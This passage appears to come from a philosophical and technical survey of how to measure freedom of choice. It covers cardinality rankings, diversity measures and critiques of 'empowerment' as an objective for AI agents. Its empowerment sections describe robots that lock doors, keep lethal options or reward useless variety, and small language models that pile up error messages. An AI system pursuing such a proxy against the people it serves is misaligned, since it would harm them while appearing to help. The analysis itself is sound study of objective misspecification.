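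His simplest rule compares the number of good enough options in each set, counting zero as one, and breaks ties by the total number of options. The wonderful set scores 3 and the awful set scores 1, and adding a hundred more dreadful options would not raise the awful set's score. All one-option sets still tie, so a ranking can respond to quality and keep indifference between no-choice situations.

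It does so by violating the half of independence that Foster considered beyond dispute. Suppose one person has only a wonderful option and another has only an awful one, so they tie. If both also get a terrific option, the first person has two good enough options and the second has one, which breaks the tie in the first person's favor. This seems right, because only the first person has gained a real choice. The rule is less convincing when one person has a wonderful option and nine awful ones and another has ten awful ones. They tie because each has ten options in total and fewer than two that are good enough.

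Cote ultimately thinks that such a rule measures how valuable people's freedom is in itself, rather than how much freedom they have. He thinks the quality of the options does not affect the amount of freedom.

### The amount of freedom and its value

That distinction is the main reply to Sen. Van Hees relies on it, as does the philosopher Ian Carter in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). Garnett explains it with bags of apples in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. We can ask who has more apples, who has more kinds and who has better ones, but having better apples doesn't mean having more. Garnett thinks Sen confuses these questions when he calls it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences".

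Cote answers the example of the two people going home in a similar way. The walker walks home voluntarily, because that person would have chosen to walk, but neither person is free to choose how to get home. He adds that if quality increased the amount of freedom, a person with no choice could have more freedom of choice than someone else.

This deals well with the one-option cases but is less satisfying for the wonderful and awful sets, where both people have a choice. The defender of counting has to say that the two people are equally free but that one person's freedom is worth far more. That is consistent, but it raises the question of why anyone would want to know the amount of freedom.

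Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka have argued that nobody should. On their view, what matters is whether people have particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech, and a total has no value of its own. Carter replies that freedom also has non-specific value, which means that we have reasons to want it that are not reasons to want any particular option. Money is similar, since people want more of it before they know what they will buy. Cote sets out four of Carter's arguments:

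- A newly released prisoner is glad to be free to do things in general, without having any one of them in mind.
- People's aims change, and a person with more freedom is better placed to pursue whatever aims they turn out to have.
- A liberal state is supposed to stay neutral between ways of life, so it should not decide which options are worth having.
- Living autonomously includes taking risks, making sacrifices and admitting mistakes, which can involve almost any kind of action.

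These arguments show that options can matter even if the person doesn't currently want them, but they give less support to counting options that nobody would ever want. A person whose aims may change has reason to keep a second career open, but little reason to keep a dismal option open, and a prisoner released into a choice of three awful fates might not be glad at all. The second argument supports counting only the options that someone might come to prefer, as rankings based on many possible preferences do.

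Carter's own measure leaves value out but differs from the cardinality ranking. He starts from a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, which divides the number of actions a person can perform by that number plus the number they are prevented from performing. Someone who can do 30 things and is prevented from doing 10 scores 0.75. Carter then gives more weight to actions with more extensive physical effects, so clapping one's hands counts for more if the noise starts an avalanche. Empowerment doesn't weight actions this way, because it depends on how well the agent can produce different outcomes, not on how large those outcomes are.

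The formula can also assign different amounts of freedom to people who have no choice. If two slaves can each do only what they are told, it rates the stronger one as less free, because that slave is prevented from doing more. Cote regards this as a reason to reject the formula, on the grounds that both slaves have equally little freedom. So one can leave the value of options out of the measure and still reject the axiom that Sen attacked.

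### Can a total be neutral?

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer takes a position between Sen and Carter. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2010), he holds that a person is free to do something if and only if they are able to do it, regardless of its value. He imagines Kevin, a gifted pianist who will develop his talent only if someone chains him to the piano for several hours a day. If only opportunities that help Kevin's art count as freedoms, the chains take no freedom from him. Kramer finds that conclusion sinister. In his view, Kevin has lost some freedoms, even if the loss serves a good purpose.

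Kramer aims this example at theories that equate freedom with some kind of achievement, but it is also a problem for the indirect utility ranking. If playing the piano is what Kevin most wants to do, that ranking too ranks his options as high with the chains as without them.

Kramer disagrees with Carter about how to add freedoms up. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), he argues that whether a person has a particular freedom is a matter of fact, but that nobody can determine a person's overall freedom without some evaluative assumptions. According to Garnett, Kramer accepts that people sometimes misjudge which freedoms are important, and that this is a reason to give every freedom some credit. But he thinks such judgements are very often correct, so a measure need not ignore them.

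Kramer also accuses Carter of begging the question. "Overall freedom" can mean a pure quantity or a partly evaluative total, and Carter assumes that his opponents are trying to measure the pure quantity. Garnett replies that the dispute is about what "an amount of freedom" means, and that an amount requires a purely quantitative measure. This reply settles little beyond how to use the word "amount". Garnett himself thinks that a state should assess people's freedom by its quantity, its variety and the value of the particular options, which is close to what Kramer wants a total to measure.

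Garnett's more useful point is that quantity should count more relative to value when there are stronger reasons to stay neutral about what is valuable. These reasons include the risk that officials are wrong about what is valuable, the benefits of letting people experiment, and the unfairness of coercing people for reasons they can reasonably reject. The weights are therefore open to argument rather than a matter of taste, though people who disagree about the reasons will also disagree about the totals.

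The economist Robert Sugden doubts that even a purely quantitative measure can be neutral. Carter measures actions by how far they move physical objects, and Sugden asks why a physicist's view of change should take priority over a biologist's or an artist's. Any measure has to divide up the world in some way, and he thinks this will always disadvantage original ways of living.

Carter answers that a measure can be value-neutral without being independent of all values. Liberals have moral reasons for choosing a physical measure, but the measure itself does not imply that one way of life is better than another. Garnett broadly agrees. If we value freedom because it gives people room to develop in their own ways, that reason can help us decide which kind of opportunity to measure. This answers the charge that measurement is impossible, but it also means that the choice between measures is partly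 ethical. Someone who reports only the number of options has therefore already made a judgement about what matters.

### When more options are a burden

A long menu can be a nuisance even if every dish is good, because comparing the dishes takes time and the diner may worry about having picked the wrong one. Foster notes in passing that a larger set gives a better opportunity only if the burden of deciding does not outweigh the benefit of the added options.

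If the drawbacks of the long menu outweigh its benefits, the guest is worse off with it. That doesn't mean the guest is less free, so in this case the distinction between the amount of freedom and its value supports counting options. Cote similarly argues that adding an option so good that it makes the decision trivial may make choosing less interesting, but doesn't reduce the person's freedom to choose.

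The burden of choosing is a more serious problem for anyone who uses a measure of freedom as a target. The indirect utility ranking assumes that people find their best option without effort. Empowerment makes the same kind of assumption, because its formula takes a maximum and ignores the effort of finding it. An agent with a thousand actions is scored as if it already knew the best way to use them, however long it would take to work that out.

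## Does empowerment credit worthless and harmful states?

Empowerment gives equal credit to every outcome that an agent can reliably bring about. When outcomes are certain, it ranks situations the same way counting does, so Sen's complaint that three dreadful options count for as much as three wonderful ones applies to it too. Extra outcomes that nobody cares about also cause trouble, even if they aren't dreadful.

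### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a world in which a person's empowerment is highest when they cannot attain any of their goals. We can picture it as a hall with four doors, each leading to a room the person might want to enter. A board on the wall has seven switches that control nothing. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. Once they enter a room, they stay there. A robot can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and free the switches.

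Nothing in this world happens by chance, so their version of empowerment is log₂ of the number of different histories the person can produce.

With the switches free, each step has eight possible outcomes, because the person can flip any of the seven switches or leave the board as it is. Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. Over three steps, that makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the doors unlocked, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore lock the doors, even though unlocking them would let the person reach any room with certainty.

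Choosing among four rooms takes only 2 bits. The other 1.70 bits in the lower score come from being able to choose when, or whether, to go in. The person might use the free switches to signal which room they want, but that would also take only 2 bits, so it would not justify a score of 9.

With N goals, m switches and T steps, the two scores are

switches free: T log₂(m + 1)

doors unlocked: log₂(NT + 1)

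Each further step multiplies the number of histories for the board by m + 1 but adds only N to the number for the doors. If there are at least N + 1 switches, the board scores higher at every horizon. The gap has no upper limit, because adding switches raises only the board's score. With 1,023 switches and three steps, the board scores 30 bits and the doors still score 3.70. With seven switches and ten steps, the board also scores 30 bits and the doors score 5.36.

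The result holds under two changes to the set-up. If the person could move freely among the hall and the four rooms at every step, there would be 125 histories, or 6.97 bits, still less than 9. If we count only end states, three steps on the board can produce 64 different patterns of switches, or 6 bits, while the doors lead to five possible locations, or 2.32 bits.

In real surroundings, as in the hall, a person can bring about far more states than they have goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. When Song and colleagues tested small language models on customer service, the models collected different error messages, which was like flipping the hall's useless switches.

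Empowerment excludes some worthless variety, such as white noise on a television that the agent cannot control. This is clearly right, because living among unpredictable events does not make a person freer. But suppose the viewer gets a remote control that selects one of 512 distinct patterns of static. The patterns are still worthless, yet the remote control alone provides 9 bits of empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar tendency in agents rewarded with mutual information, which may stay in a small area because it has many states they can switch between.

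### The option to die

Empowerment credits harmful outcomes in the same way. Suppose a person can reliably bring about any one of four distinct outcomes, three safe and one lethal. Their empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Removing the lethal option lowers it to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Over two steps, a person can choose again only if the first choice was safe. Twelve histories begin with a safe choice and one begins with death, so the score is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Without the lethal option there are nine histories, and the score is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

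Being dead scores zero because a dead person can produce only one history, but being able to die adds to the score. Salge and Polani (2017) accept this in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, which proposes that robots should protect people by protecting their empowerment. They describe an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, even though it would not jump, since it would have less control after the fall.

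This is fairly harmless when an agent maximises its own empowerment. It is more worrying when a robot maximises a person's empowerment. The robot then has a reason to give the person lethal options and none to take them away, and the person might use them by mistake or in a moment of despair.

Pain that leaves no lasting damage earns even more credit than death. Suppose the fourth option is an electric shock that hurts but leaves the person able to do everything they could do before. The scores, in bits, are:

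| Steps | Three safe options | With a lethal fourth option | With a painful fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.70 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 5.32 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 15.85 | 16.43 | 20.00 |

The lethal option adds at most 0.58 bits, because a person can use it only once. The shock adds 0.42 bits at every step, so its contribution grows with the horizon.

In both cases the person can at least decline the harmful option. An inescapable nuisance may also raise empowerment if the person can vary it. If a robot installs a siren with eight volume settings, all of them unbearably loud, the person gains up to 3 bits of empowerment with each choice of setting. A siren with a single setting does not change empowerment unless the noise interferes with what the person can do. Similarly, someone in constant pain who can still do as much as ever has the same empowerment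 as someone in no pain.

### Do longer horizons exclude harm?

Defenders of empowerment can reply that the worst harms destroy a person's ability to act. Salge and Polani say that an agent needs no separate penalty for death, because its empowerment vanishes when it dies. They describe a companion character in a computer game that always kept out of the player's line of fire. The companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the model predicted a loss of empowerment if the companion stood in the way.

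The argument works only if the horizon extends beyond the harm. In *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, Anthony (2017) describes an agent that can reach eight states in three steps from either of two starting points. From one, all eight are dead ends where the agent can do nothing more, while from the other, all eight lead to further states. Three-step empowerment is the same for both starting points. Anthony considers this a serious defect in any method meant to produce sustainable behaviour, and adds that it is hard to know a suitable horizon in advance.

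He proposes a "soft horizon", which also takes account of the empowerment the agent would have in the states it can reach. A rule that credited each reachable state in proportion to its own later empowerment would give no credit for death. It would still give full credit for the shock, since a person can do as much after a shock as before it.

A longer horizon helps with accidents even without this repair. Suppose a person near a cliff has three safe options and can also jump. Whichever safe option they choose, they have a 5% chance of falling to their death at each step. A fence would prevent every fall, deliberate or accidental. If the person can react to each new state and we count whole histories, the scores in bits are:

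| Steps | Without the fence | With the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 4.57 | 4.75 |

A robot that looked one or two steps ahead would leave the cliff open, and one that looked three steps ahead would build the fence. With a horizon of one step, the fence raises the person's score only if the risk of an accidental fall exceeds about 12%. With no risk of accidents, the fence lowers the score at every horizon because it removes the option to jump.

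Longer horizons therefore account for death, imprisonment and lasting injury when these might happen to a person against their will. They don't account for harm that leaves the person's abilities intact, and they increase the credit for useless switches. Salge and Polani also concede that their approach suits dangers with immediate consequences. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit. It would need a vastly longer horizon to account for the benefit of an environmental law that restricts people's actions now to prevent damage later.

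### When all else is equal

In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues described empowerment as a guide for situations in which an organism has no more specific drive, with particular tasks added on top of it. They never proposed it as a complete account of what is good for an agent. Salge and Polani likewise put a robot's main mission first. They suggest that empowerment could help the robot choose among actions that would accomplish the mission equally well, and they say that their rules are not a sufficient basis for ethical behaviour.

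This is a good defence of the original proposal. A robot whose task is to help the person reach the rooms has to unlock the doors, and the person loses nothing if it can free the switches as well. The defence covers any harm, including pain and noise, that the designer has included in the main objective.

It is harder to build a robot that gives the main objective priority. One way is to use empowerment only to break exact ties on the main objective. Salge and Polani discuss a strict ranking like this for combining a person's empowerment with the robot's own, and note that actions almost always differ slightly on the first criterion. The second criterion would then hardly ever affect what the robot does.

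The alternative is to add the two scores. Suppose the designer gives 100 points for making all four rooms accessible and 1 point for each bit of empowerment. At a horizon of 36 steps, the board of seven switches scores 108 bits, while the unlocked doors score 100 points plus 7.18 bits, so the robot locks the doors. Because the empowerment gap between the two interfaces has no upper limit, no fixed number of points per bit is safe for every number of switches and every horizon.

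The defence does not apply when empowerment is the only objective. A robot meant to help someone by raising their empowerment, without finding out what they want, has no other criterion on which the options could be equal.

### Could any state come to be valued?

A state that seems worthless now might later become somebody's goal, so we might do best to preserve people's ability to bring about as many states as possible. Basteck and Lojkine's justification for counting outcomes relied on a similar assumption, that every order of preference is equally likely.

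Ji and colleagues tested this reasoning mathematically. In their model, an agent first learns a set of skills, each of which leads to some distribution over future states. It then receives a reward function and uses the skill that earns the highest average reward. They draw the reward for each state independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states. If I is the mutual information between skills and future states, in bits, they prove that

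average reward of the best skill ≥ about 0.34 × I

This supports the defence, since an agent with high empowerment is guaranteed some ability to adapt to whatever it is later asked to do. However, the proof assumes that rewards vary equally from state to state, with no state more likely than another to be valuable. For the person with three safe options and one lethal one, death would then be the favourite outcome in a quarter of cases. The model also implies that people care as much about the position of a useless switch as about which room they are in.

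Without that assumption, the guarantee can disappear. Ji and colleagues show that it shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance in reward across all directions, or weighted combinations of states. They also construct worlds in which empowerment is arbitrarily large but every skill earns the same reward, because the rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills cannot affect. The board of switches is such a world if people care only about the rooms. The guarantee can also fail in continuous worlds where similar states have similar rewards, because an agent may have a lot of control over differences too small to matter.

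Even when every state is equally likely to be valuable, more empowerment does not always mean a better chance of a good outcome. Ann's two reliable buttons give her 1 bit of empowerment, while Carla's original three, which light the intended lamp 80% of the time, give her only 0.66 bits. Suppose the value of each lamp is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both women learn the values before they press a button. Ann can then expect a value of 0.56 and Carla 0.59. Carla can expect more despite having less empowerment, because her third lamp adds more value than her buttons' unreliability takes away. Ji and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a lower bound that cannot be used to rank states.

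The defence is partly right, because for almost any outcome there are a few people who would choose it. Rosa Parks chose arrest, and a terminally ill person may value the option to die. This is a reason to give unusual options some credit, but less than options that many people want. Suppose one person in a thousand would choose the lethal outcome and the rest are evenly divided among the three safe ones. Removing the lethal option then denies one person in a thousand their favourite, compared with one in four if all four outcomes were equally popular. Suppes's entropy of actual choices reflects this difference, since the lethal option adds 0.01 bits in the first case and 0.42 bits in the second.

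### Weighting by relevance and by value

The simplest fix is to leave irrelevant facts out of the description of the outcome. Salge and Polani observe that the choice of sensors acts as a hidden setting in the calculation, because it determines which differences between states count. They suggest keeping the sensors associated with "capabilities worth preserving". If the description records only which room the person is in, the board of switches scores zero, and the unlocked doors still score 3.70 bits. The designers of the Crafter agent made such a choice when they left hunger and injuries out of its empowerment.

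This solves the problem of the switches, because we can describe the rooms without mentioning them, but not the problem of the cliff, because a sensor that detects where a person is standing will also detect when they are lying at the bottom.

Another approach replaces single actions with attempts to achieve goals. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calculates empowerment from a "goal kernel", which describes the transitions that result from pursuing goals rather than taking single steps. In one example, a door affects single-step empowerment only when the agent is close to it but affects goal-kernel empowerment throughout the space, so the method also makes it easier to look far ahead. If nobody lists the positions of the switches as goals, flipping them no longer counts as an option. But the channel capacity still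 depends only on whether different attempts have different results, so a harmful goal on the list would count as much as a good one.

Heitzig and Potham add up a person's chances of attaining each possible goal instead of using channel capacity. Their measure can also ignore the switches, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities connecting it to empowerment. However, it does not automatically exclude harmful states, because it treats all goals equally and requires every state, including death, to belong to at least one goal.

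To exclude harm, we have to include the value of outcomes. Rommeswinkel's formula does this by adding the average value of the outcomes to the mutual information. If we give both terms equal weight and choose the probabilities that make the total as large as possible, as empowerment does, a set of certain outcomes scores

log₂ Σ 2^v(x)

where v(x) is the value of outcome x, in bits. An outcome with a value of 0 counts as one option, an outcome with a value of −1 counts as half an option, and an outcome with a value of −10 counts as about a thousandth. If the three safe outcomes have a value of 0 and death has a value of −10, removing the lethal option lowers the score by less than 0.001 bits. A person with four options that are all as bad as death scores −8.

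The formula also handles the painful shock and the siren if somebody assigns them low enough values, but it doesn't handle the switches. Flipping them is neither good nor bad, so each of the 512 histories on the board has a value of 0, and together they still score 9 bits. The robot will unlock the doors only if entering a room is worth more than about 5.4 bits, and adding more switches raises that threshold. A designer who wants to exclude both useless switches and lethal options therefore has to specify which differences matter and how good the outcomes are. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment to avoid having to specify such things for each new task.

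## Do near-identical options count separately?

Anyone who counts options also has to decide which differences matter. Pattanaik and Xu gave the standard example against their own theorem. One person can travel by train or in a red car, and another can travel in a blue car or a red car. Both have two options, so counting ranks them as equally free, although the second person's options differ only in colour.

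Two of the three axioms together produce this result. Indifference between no-choice situations implies that {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom. Independence, the axiom that Pattanaik and Xu suspected, implies that adding the red car to both sets keeps them tied, however similar the red car is to the blue one.

Entropy has the same weakness. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, object to its use in biology because it assigns the same diversity to a world with equal numbers of two fly species as to one with equal numbers of chimpanzees and seahorses. Suppes's measure would give 1 bit of freedom to commuters who divide evenly between blue and red cars, and empowerment gives the same value to any two distinguishable end states, however alike they are.

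### Range, extremes and groups

Several proposed repairs treat options as points in a space, with similar options close together. Klemisch-Ahlert compares sets by their range, which she measures by the convex hull. For points on a flat surface, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Rosenbaum's *On Measuring Freedom* (2000) also equates freedom with the range of possible actions, but measures that range by the greatest distance between any two options. Both rules rank the train and the red car above the two cars.

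Van Hees tests both rules on freedom of speech. Suppose we can arrange opinions on a line from left to right. One speaker may voice only the two extreme opinions, while another may also voice many opinions in between. Both rules rank the speakers as equally free, because the moderate opinions don't extend the range.

Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this result. She holds that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions a speaker may express, and that allowing moderate ones as well does not increase it. Van Hees replies that many Western countries allow every position except those of the extreme right. Under either rule, their citizens have less freedom of speech than people who may voice only the two extremes. Rosenbaum concedes that the example is a problem and that a measure might also have to count the options.

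Bervoets and Gravel show which assumptions lead to the greatest-distance rule. They don't need numerical distances, only a ranking of pairs from most to least dissimilar. Their three axioms are:

- Two-option sets rank in the order of how dissimilar their options are.
- A set is at least as diverse as any set it contains.
- If A is at least as diverse as B and C combined, B and D combined, and C and D combined, it is at least as diverse as all three combined.

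The third axiom causes the trouble because it stops several moderate differences from outweighing one large one. In Bervoets and Gravel's example, people can travel between two cities by foot, bike, car or train, and foot and train are the most dissimilar pair. The set {foot, train} therefore ties with the set of all four and ranks above {bike, car, train}. If we break ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs, the set of all four ranks above {foot, train}, but {bike, car, train} still ranks below {foot, train}. Bervoets and Gravel admit that their rule gives the most dissimilar pair a "veto power".

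In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting groups of similar options instead. As Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) explain in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, we first decide whether each pair of options is similar. We then divide the set into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another. The score is the number of groups. The two cars form one group, while the train and the red car form two. The rule also works better for the speakers. With five opinions, each similar only to its neighbours, the two extremes form two groups and the full range forms three.

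However, the rule doesn't account for degrees of similarity. Van Hees points out that a red bus has far more in common with a blue train than a glass of red wine does. If we class neither the bus nor the wine as similar to the train, the rule ranks {red bus, blue train} equally with {red wine, blue train}. If no two options are similar, the rule is the same as counting. It also ranks {blue car, red car} equally with {red car}, so a choice of colour adds no freedom.

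### Van Hees's impossibility result

Van Hees tried to keep Pattanaik and Xu's approach while allowing for degrees of similarity. He replaced their independence axiom with one that depends on distance. If two sets offer equal freedom and both gain the same new option, the set further from that option now offers more freedom. If both are equally far from it, they still offer equal freedom. If one set already offered more freedom, it still does as long as it is at least as far from the new option as the other set.

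To apply this axiom, we need to define the distance from an option to a set. The most familiar definition is the distance to the set's nearest member, but this produces a contradiction with just four equally spaced options.

In this example, a holiday in Greece can last one, two, three or four weeks, and the distance between two holidays is the difference in their lengths, in weeks. Maria can take only the one-week holiday, and Nikos only the four-week one. In the steps below, each number stands for a holiday of that many weeks.

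1. {1} I {4}, by indifference between no-choice situations.
2. Both gain the three-week holiday. It is two weeks from Maria's holiday and one week from Nikos's, so {1, 3} P {3, 4}.
3. Both gain the two-week holiday. Its nearest neighbour is one week away in both sets, so Maria stays ahead, and {1, 2, 3} P {2, 3, 4}.
4. Now start again and add the two-week holiday first. It is one week from Maria's holiday and two weeks from Nikos's, so {2, 4} P {1, 2}.
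5. Both gain the three-week holiday. Its nearest neighbour is one week away in both sets, so Nikos stays ahead, and {2, 3, 4} P {1, 2, 3}.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so no ranking can satisfy both axioms. The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is transitive or that it can compare every pair of sets.

The contradiction arises because the distance to the nearest member leaves out the other members. In step 3, the two-week holiday falls between Maria's two options and is one week from each. It is one week from Nikos's three-week holiday but two weeks from his four-week holiday. It therefore adds more variety to his set than to hers, but the distance to the nearest member is one week in both cases. Step 5 leaves out the same kind of information in Maria's case.

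Giving up indifference between no-choice situations doesn't solve the problem. Van Hees also considers an axiom that compares adding either of two options to the same set. It says that the more distant option adds more freedom and that equally distant options add the same amount. For transitive rankings, this axiom alone produces a contradiction in the example of the same four holidays. Measuring distance to the furthest member of the set instead of the nearest brings back the original contradiction. A weighted average of the nearest and furthest distances fails with five equally spaced options, under a somewhat stronger axiom.

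Adding up the distances to all the members avoids these contradictions. In step 3, the two-week holiday then adds 1 + 1 = 2 to Maria's total and 1 + 2 = 3 to Nikos's, so both totals are 4. But a sum can increase more for a near-duplicate than for a clearly different option. Suppose a traveller can already go away for 7 or 21 days. A 14-day holiday adds 7 + 7 = 14, while a 6-day holiday adds 1 + 15 = 16, although it is almost the same as the 7-day one.

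The fault is even clearer with the cars. If each car is 10 away from the train and the cars are 1 apart, adding the red car to {train} adds 10. Adding the blue car as well adds 11, so the second car counts for more than the first. Van Hees proposes a further axiom that a near-duplicate never adds more freedom than an option clearly different from everything in the set. He proves that this axiom conflicts with the rule that more distant options add more freedom, whether we use sums or averages.

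### Weitzman's measure

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure of diversity in 1992. In the simplest version, we build up a set one option at a time, and the total grows by each new option's distance from the nearest option already in the set. Nehring and Puppe explain in *Diversity* that the total usually depends on the order. Adding the holidays in the order three, four, two gives 1 + 1 = 2, while the order two, four, three gives 2 + 1 = 3.

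The total depends on the order unless, among any three options, the two greatest distances are equal. The train and the two cars meet this condition, with distances of 10, 10 and 1, so their total is 11 in any order. Distances in an evolutionary tree can meet it too, but the lengths of the holidays don't.

Weitzman also gave a more general version, and Bossert and colleagues show how to calculate it by elimination. We find the option with the closest neighbour, record the distance between them, remove that option and repeat until only one option is left. If several options have equally close neighbours, we remove the one whose next neighbour is closest. The score is the sum of the recorded distances.

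In {2, 3, 4}, the three-week holiday has a neighbour one week away on each side, so we remove it first and record 1. The other two holidays are two weeks apart, so we add 2, for a score of 3. Maria's set {1, 2, 3} also scores 3, so she and Nikos tie. If the four holidays were four opinions, the two extremes alone would score 3 and the full range would score 5, so including the moderate opinions raises the score.

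This measure avoids van Hees's result because it satisfies only a weaker form of independence. Bossert and colleagues require two sets to keep their order only when the option added to each would be eliminated first and is equally far from its nearest neighbour in both sets. The weaker axiom doesn't apply in step 3 because the two-week holiday would be eliminated first from Maria's set, but the three-week holiday would be eliminated first from Nikos's.

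The drawback is that an option can raise a larger set's score by more than a smaller set's. Adding the two-week holiday raises the score of {3} by 1, but it raises the score of {3, 4} by 2, from 1 to 3. Nehring and Puppe find this counterintuitive, since a larger set should make it harder for a new option to contribute something different.

### Counting attributes instead of distances

Nehring and Puppe start from the attributes that make options alike or different. Each attribute A has a weight λ, and the diversity of a set S is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has:

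v(S) = Σ λ(A), over all attributes A that some member of S has

An attribute counts only once, however many members of a set share it. Whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so their joint score is the sum of their separate scores minus the weight of "being a mammal".

In the transport example, suppose "being a train" has a weight of 10, "being a car" a weight of 9, and each colour of car a weight of 1. Each option on its own then scores 10, so situations with no choice still rank equally. The train and the red car together score 20, while the two cars score 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. An option never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets, because the extra members can only duplicate its attributes.

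The approach also clarifies the dispute about the speakers. A moderate opinion adds the weight of any attributes it has that neither extreme has, such as a willingness to compromise. If no such attribute matters, Klemisch-Ahlert is right that moderate opinions add nothing. The two-week holiday likewise adds nothing to {1, 3}. The distance from one week to three equals the distance from one to two plus the distance from two to three, and weighted attributes can produce such distances only if every attribute of the two-week holiday is shared with at least one of the others.

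Sometimes even all the pairwise distances between options don't determine their diversity. Nehring and Puppe give an example using strings of ones and zeros, which we can read as coffees that each have or lack milk, sugar, ice and cinnamon. Two cafés both serve plain coffee, coffee with ice and cinnamon, and coffee with milk and ice. The first café's fourth drink has sugar and ice, and the second's has milk and cinnamon. On each menu, any two drinks differ in exactly two ingredients, so every measure based only on these distances ranks the menus equally. But the first menu offers a choice about all four ingredients, while the second has no drink with sugar.

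The attribute approach can detect this difference, but it may need a great many weights. Any group of options might share an attribute, so n options have 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes. The four ingredients allow 16 drinks and therefore 65,535 possible attributes. If every relevant attribute is a combination of conditions on single ingredients, such as "has milk and no sugar", the number falls to 81. If the weights for different ingredients are also independent, 12 numbers are enough.

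Somebody still has to supply those numbers, and Bervoets and Gravel doubt that even biologists could do so for species. Most would accept that a bee differs more from a chimpanzee than a salmon does from a trout, but probably not that the first difference is exactly twice the second. This objection applies to both Weitzman's distances and attribute weights.

### Measuring diversity and value together

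These diversity measures still don't consider how good the options are. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, propose a measure that covers both. They describe each option by how well the person would do on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. A set covers every point that at least one of its options equals or beats on all dimensions. The set's score is

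Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, over the region that A covers

Here v(a) is the value the person places on point a, and φ determines how much weight a point receives based on its value. If φ is constant, the score is proportional to the area or volume of the region, a measure Yongsheng Xu proposed in 2004. Xu's measure treats all dimensions as equally important, whereas v can reflect the person's own priorities.

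An option that is worse than another on every dimension, such as hopping to work on one leg when one could walk, adds nothing. Fayard and colleagues also compare having ten ways of walking to work with having one way of walking and one of cycling. If the ten walks lead to nearly the same levels of welfare, together they cover little more of the space than one walk does, while cycling can cover a new part of it.

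They illustrate the measure with three sets of options in two dimensions. Set A has one option, (10, 3). Set B has eight: (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1). Set C has two, (2, 10) and (5, 5). The value v of an option is the sum of its two numbers.

| Weight φ | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (area only) | 30 | 36 | 35 | B |
| √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | B |
| v | 195 | 204 | 210 | C |
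| v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A |

Each set ranks first under at least one choice of φ. Fayard and colleagues see this as an advantage, because someone who cares mainly about good outcomes can choose v² and someone who cares more about variety can choose √v. They leave finding a person's actual φ to future work.

The last row is hard to accept as a ranking of freedom of choice, since it places a person with one option above a person with eight. The measure gives A credit for every point below (10, 3), although none of them is on A's list. It also gives no extra credit for a second career that matches the first on every dimension, however different the work is. The measure can also be hard to calculate, because with more than two dimensions the exact method goes through every combination of the undominated options, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional option.

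### Does diversity need a separate place?

Carter denies that a measure of freedom needs a separate term for diversity. Carter (2004) argues in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* that disputes about similar options arise partly because people confuse freedom with freedom of choice. A person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain more of one without more of the other. Someone could therefore hold that a second car adds to a person's freedom but adds little to their choice of how to travel.

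Carter's measure of overall freedom identifies actions by their place in space and time. He thinks such a measure can already account for the judgement that more varied options make a person freer. On this view, if a train adds more freedom than a second car, it does so because it makes a wider range of physical actions possible.

Using physical distance to judge how different two options are works reasonably well for transport but less well for other choices. The boxes for two rival parties may be a centimetre apart on a ballot paper, while two routes for the same walk can diverge by miles. Nehring and Puppe's approach could give more weight to the difference between the parties' programmes than to the difference between the routes, but only if somebody first judged that the political difference matters more.

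## Does empowerment depend on how finely states are described?

Before we can judge how alike two options are, we have to decide that they are two options and not one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin doubted that this could be done in a principled way, because possibilities of action "are not discrete entities like apples". Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, describes Onora O'Neill's sharper version of this worry. We can divide the liberty to seek public office into as many smaller liberties as we like, for instance by naming each office and each election. We can therefore make any list of liberties as long as any other by describing its items more specifically.

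Pattanaik and Xu's theorem assumes a finite list of options but doesn't specify what belongs on it. Cote sees this as a strength, because people can fit the list to their purpose. Someone assessing freedom of speech may want to know whether people can criticise the government, not how many different sentences they can utter. Cote concedes that such a list reflects values, but replies that the axioms don't require a list of that kind. The count still depends on which list we supply, because the axioms need one.

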